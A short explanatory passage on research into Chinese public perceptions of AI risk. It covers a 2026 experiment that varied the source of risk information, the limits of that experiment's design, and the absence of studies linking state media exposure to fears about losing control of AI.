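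An experiment can show the direction of causation, because researchers decide who sees what. For *Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026), Meijuan Zhang gave 635 Chinese adults information about AI risks in April 2026. Zhang varied whether the risk was visible and which of six sources the information came from, including the government, traditional media, scientists and AI companies, and measured trust in AI and fear of it. Zhang has published the raw data but no results. The design has 12 groups of about 53 people each, enough to detect a large effect but probably not a small one. It also tests a single message, whereas people absorb years of news.

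No published study appears to link exposure to Xinhua, People's Daily or CCTV with beliefs about losing control of AI. Surveys could have compared answers before and after major stories such as the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026 and Qiushi's warning in November, but the surveys that measured worry about AI in China all predate both events.
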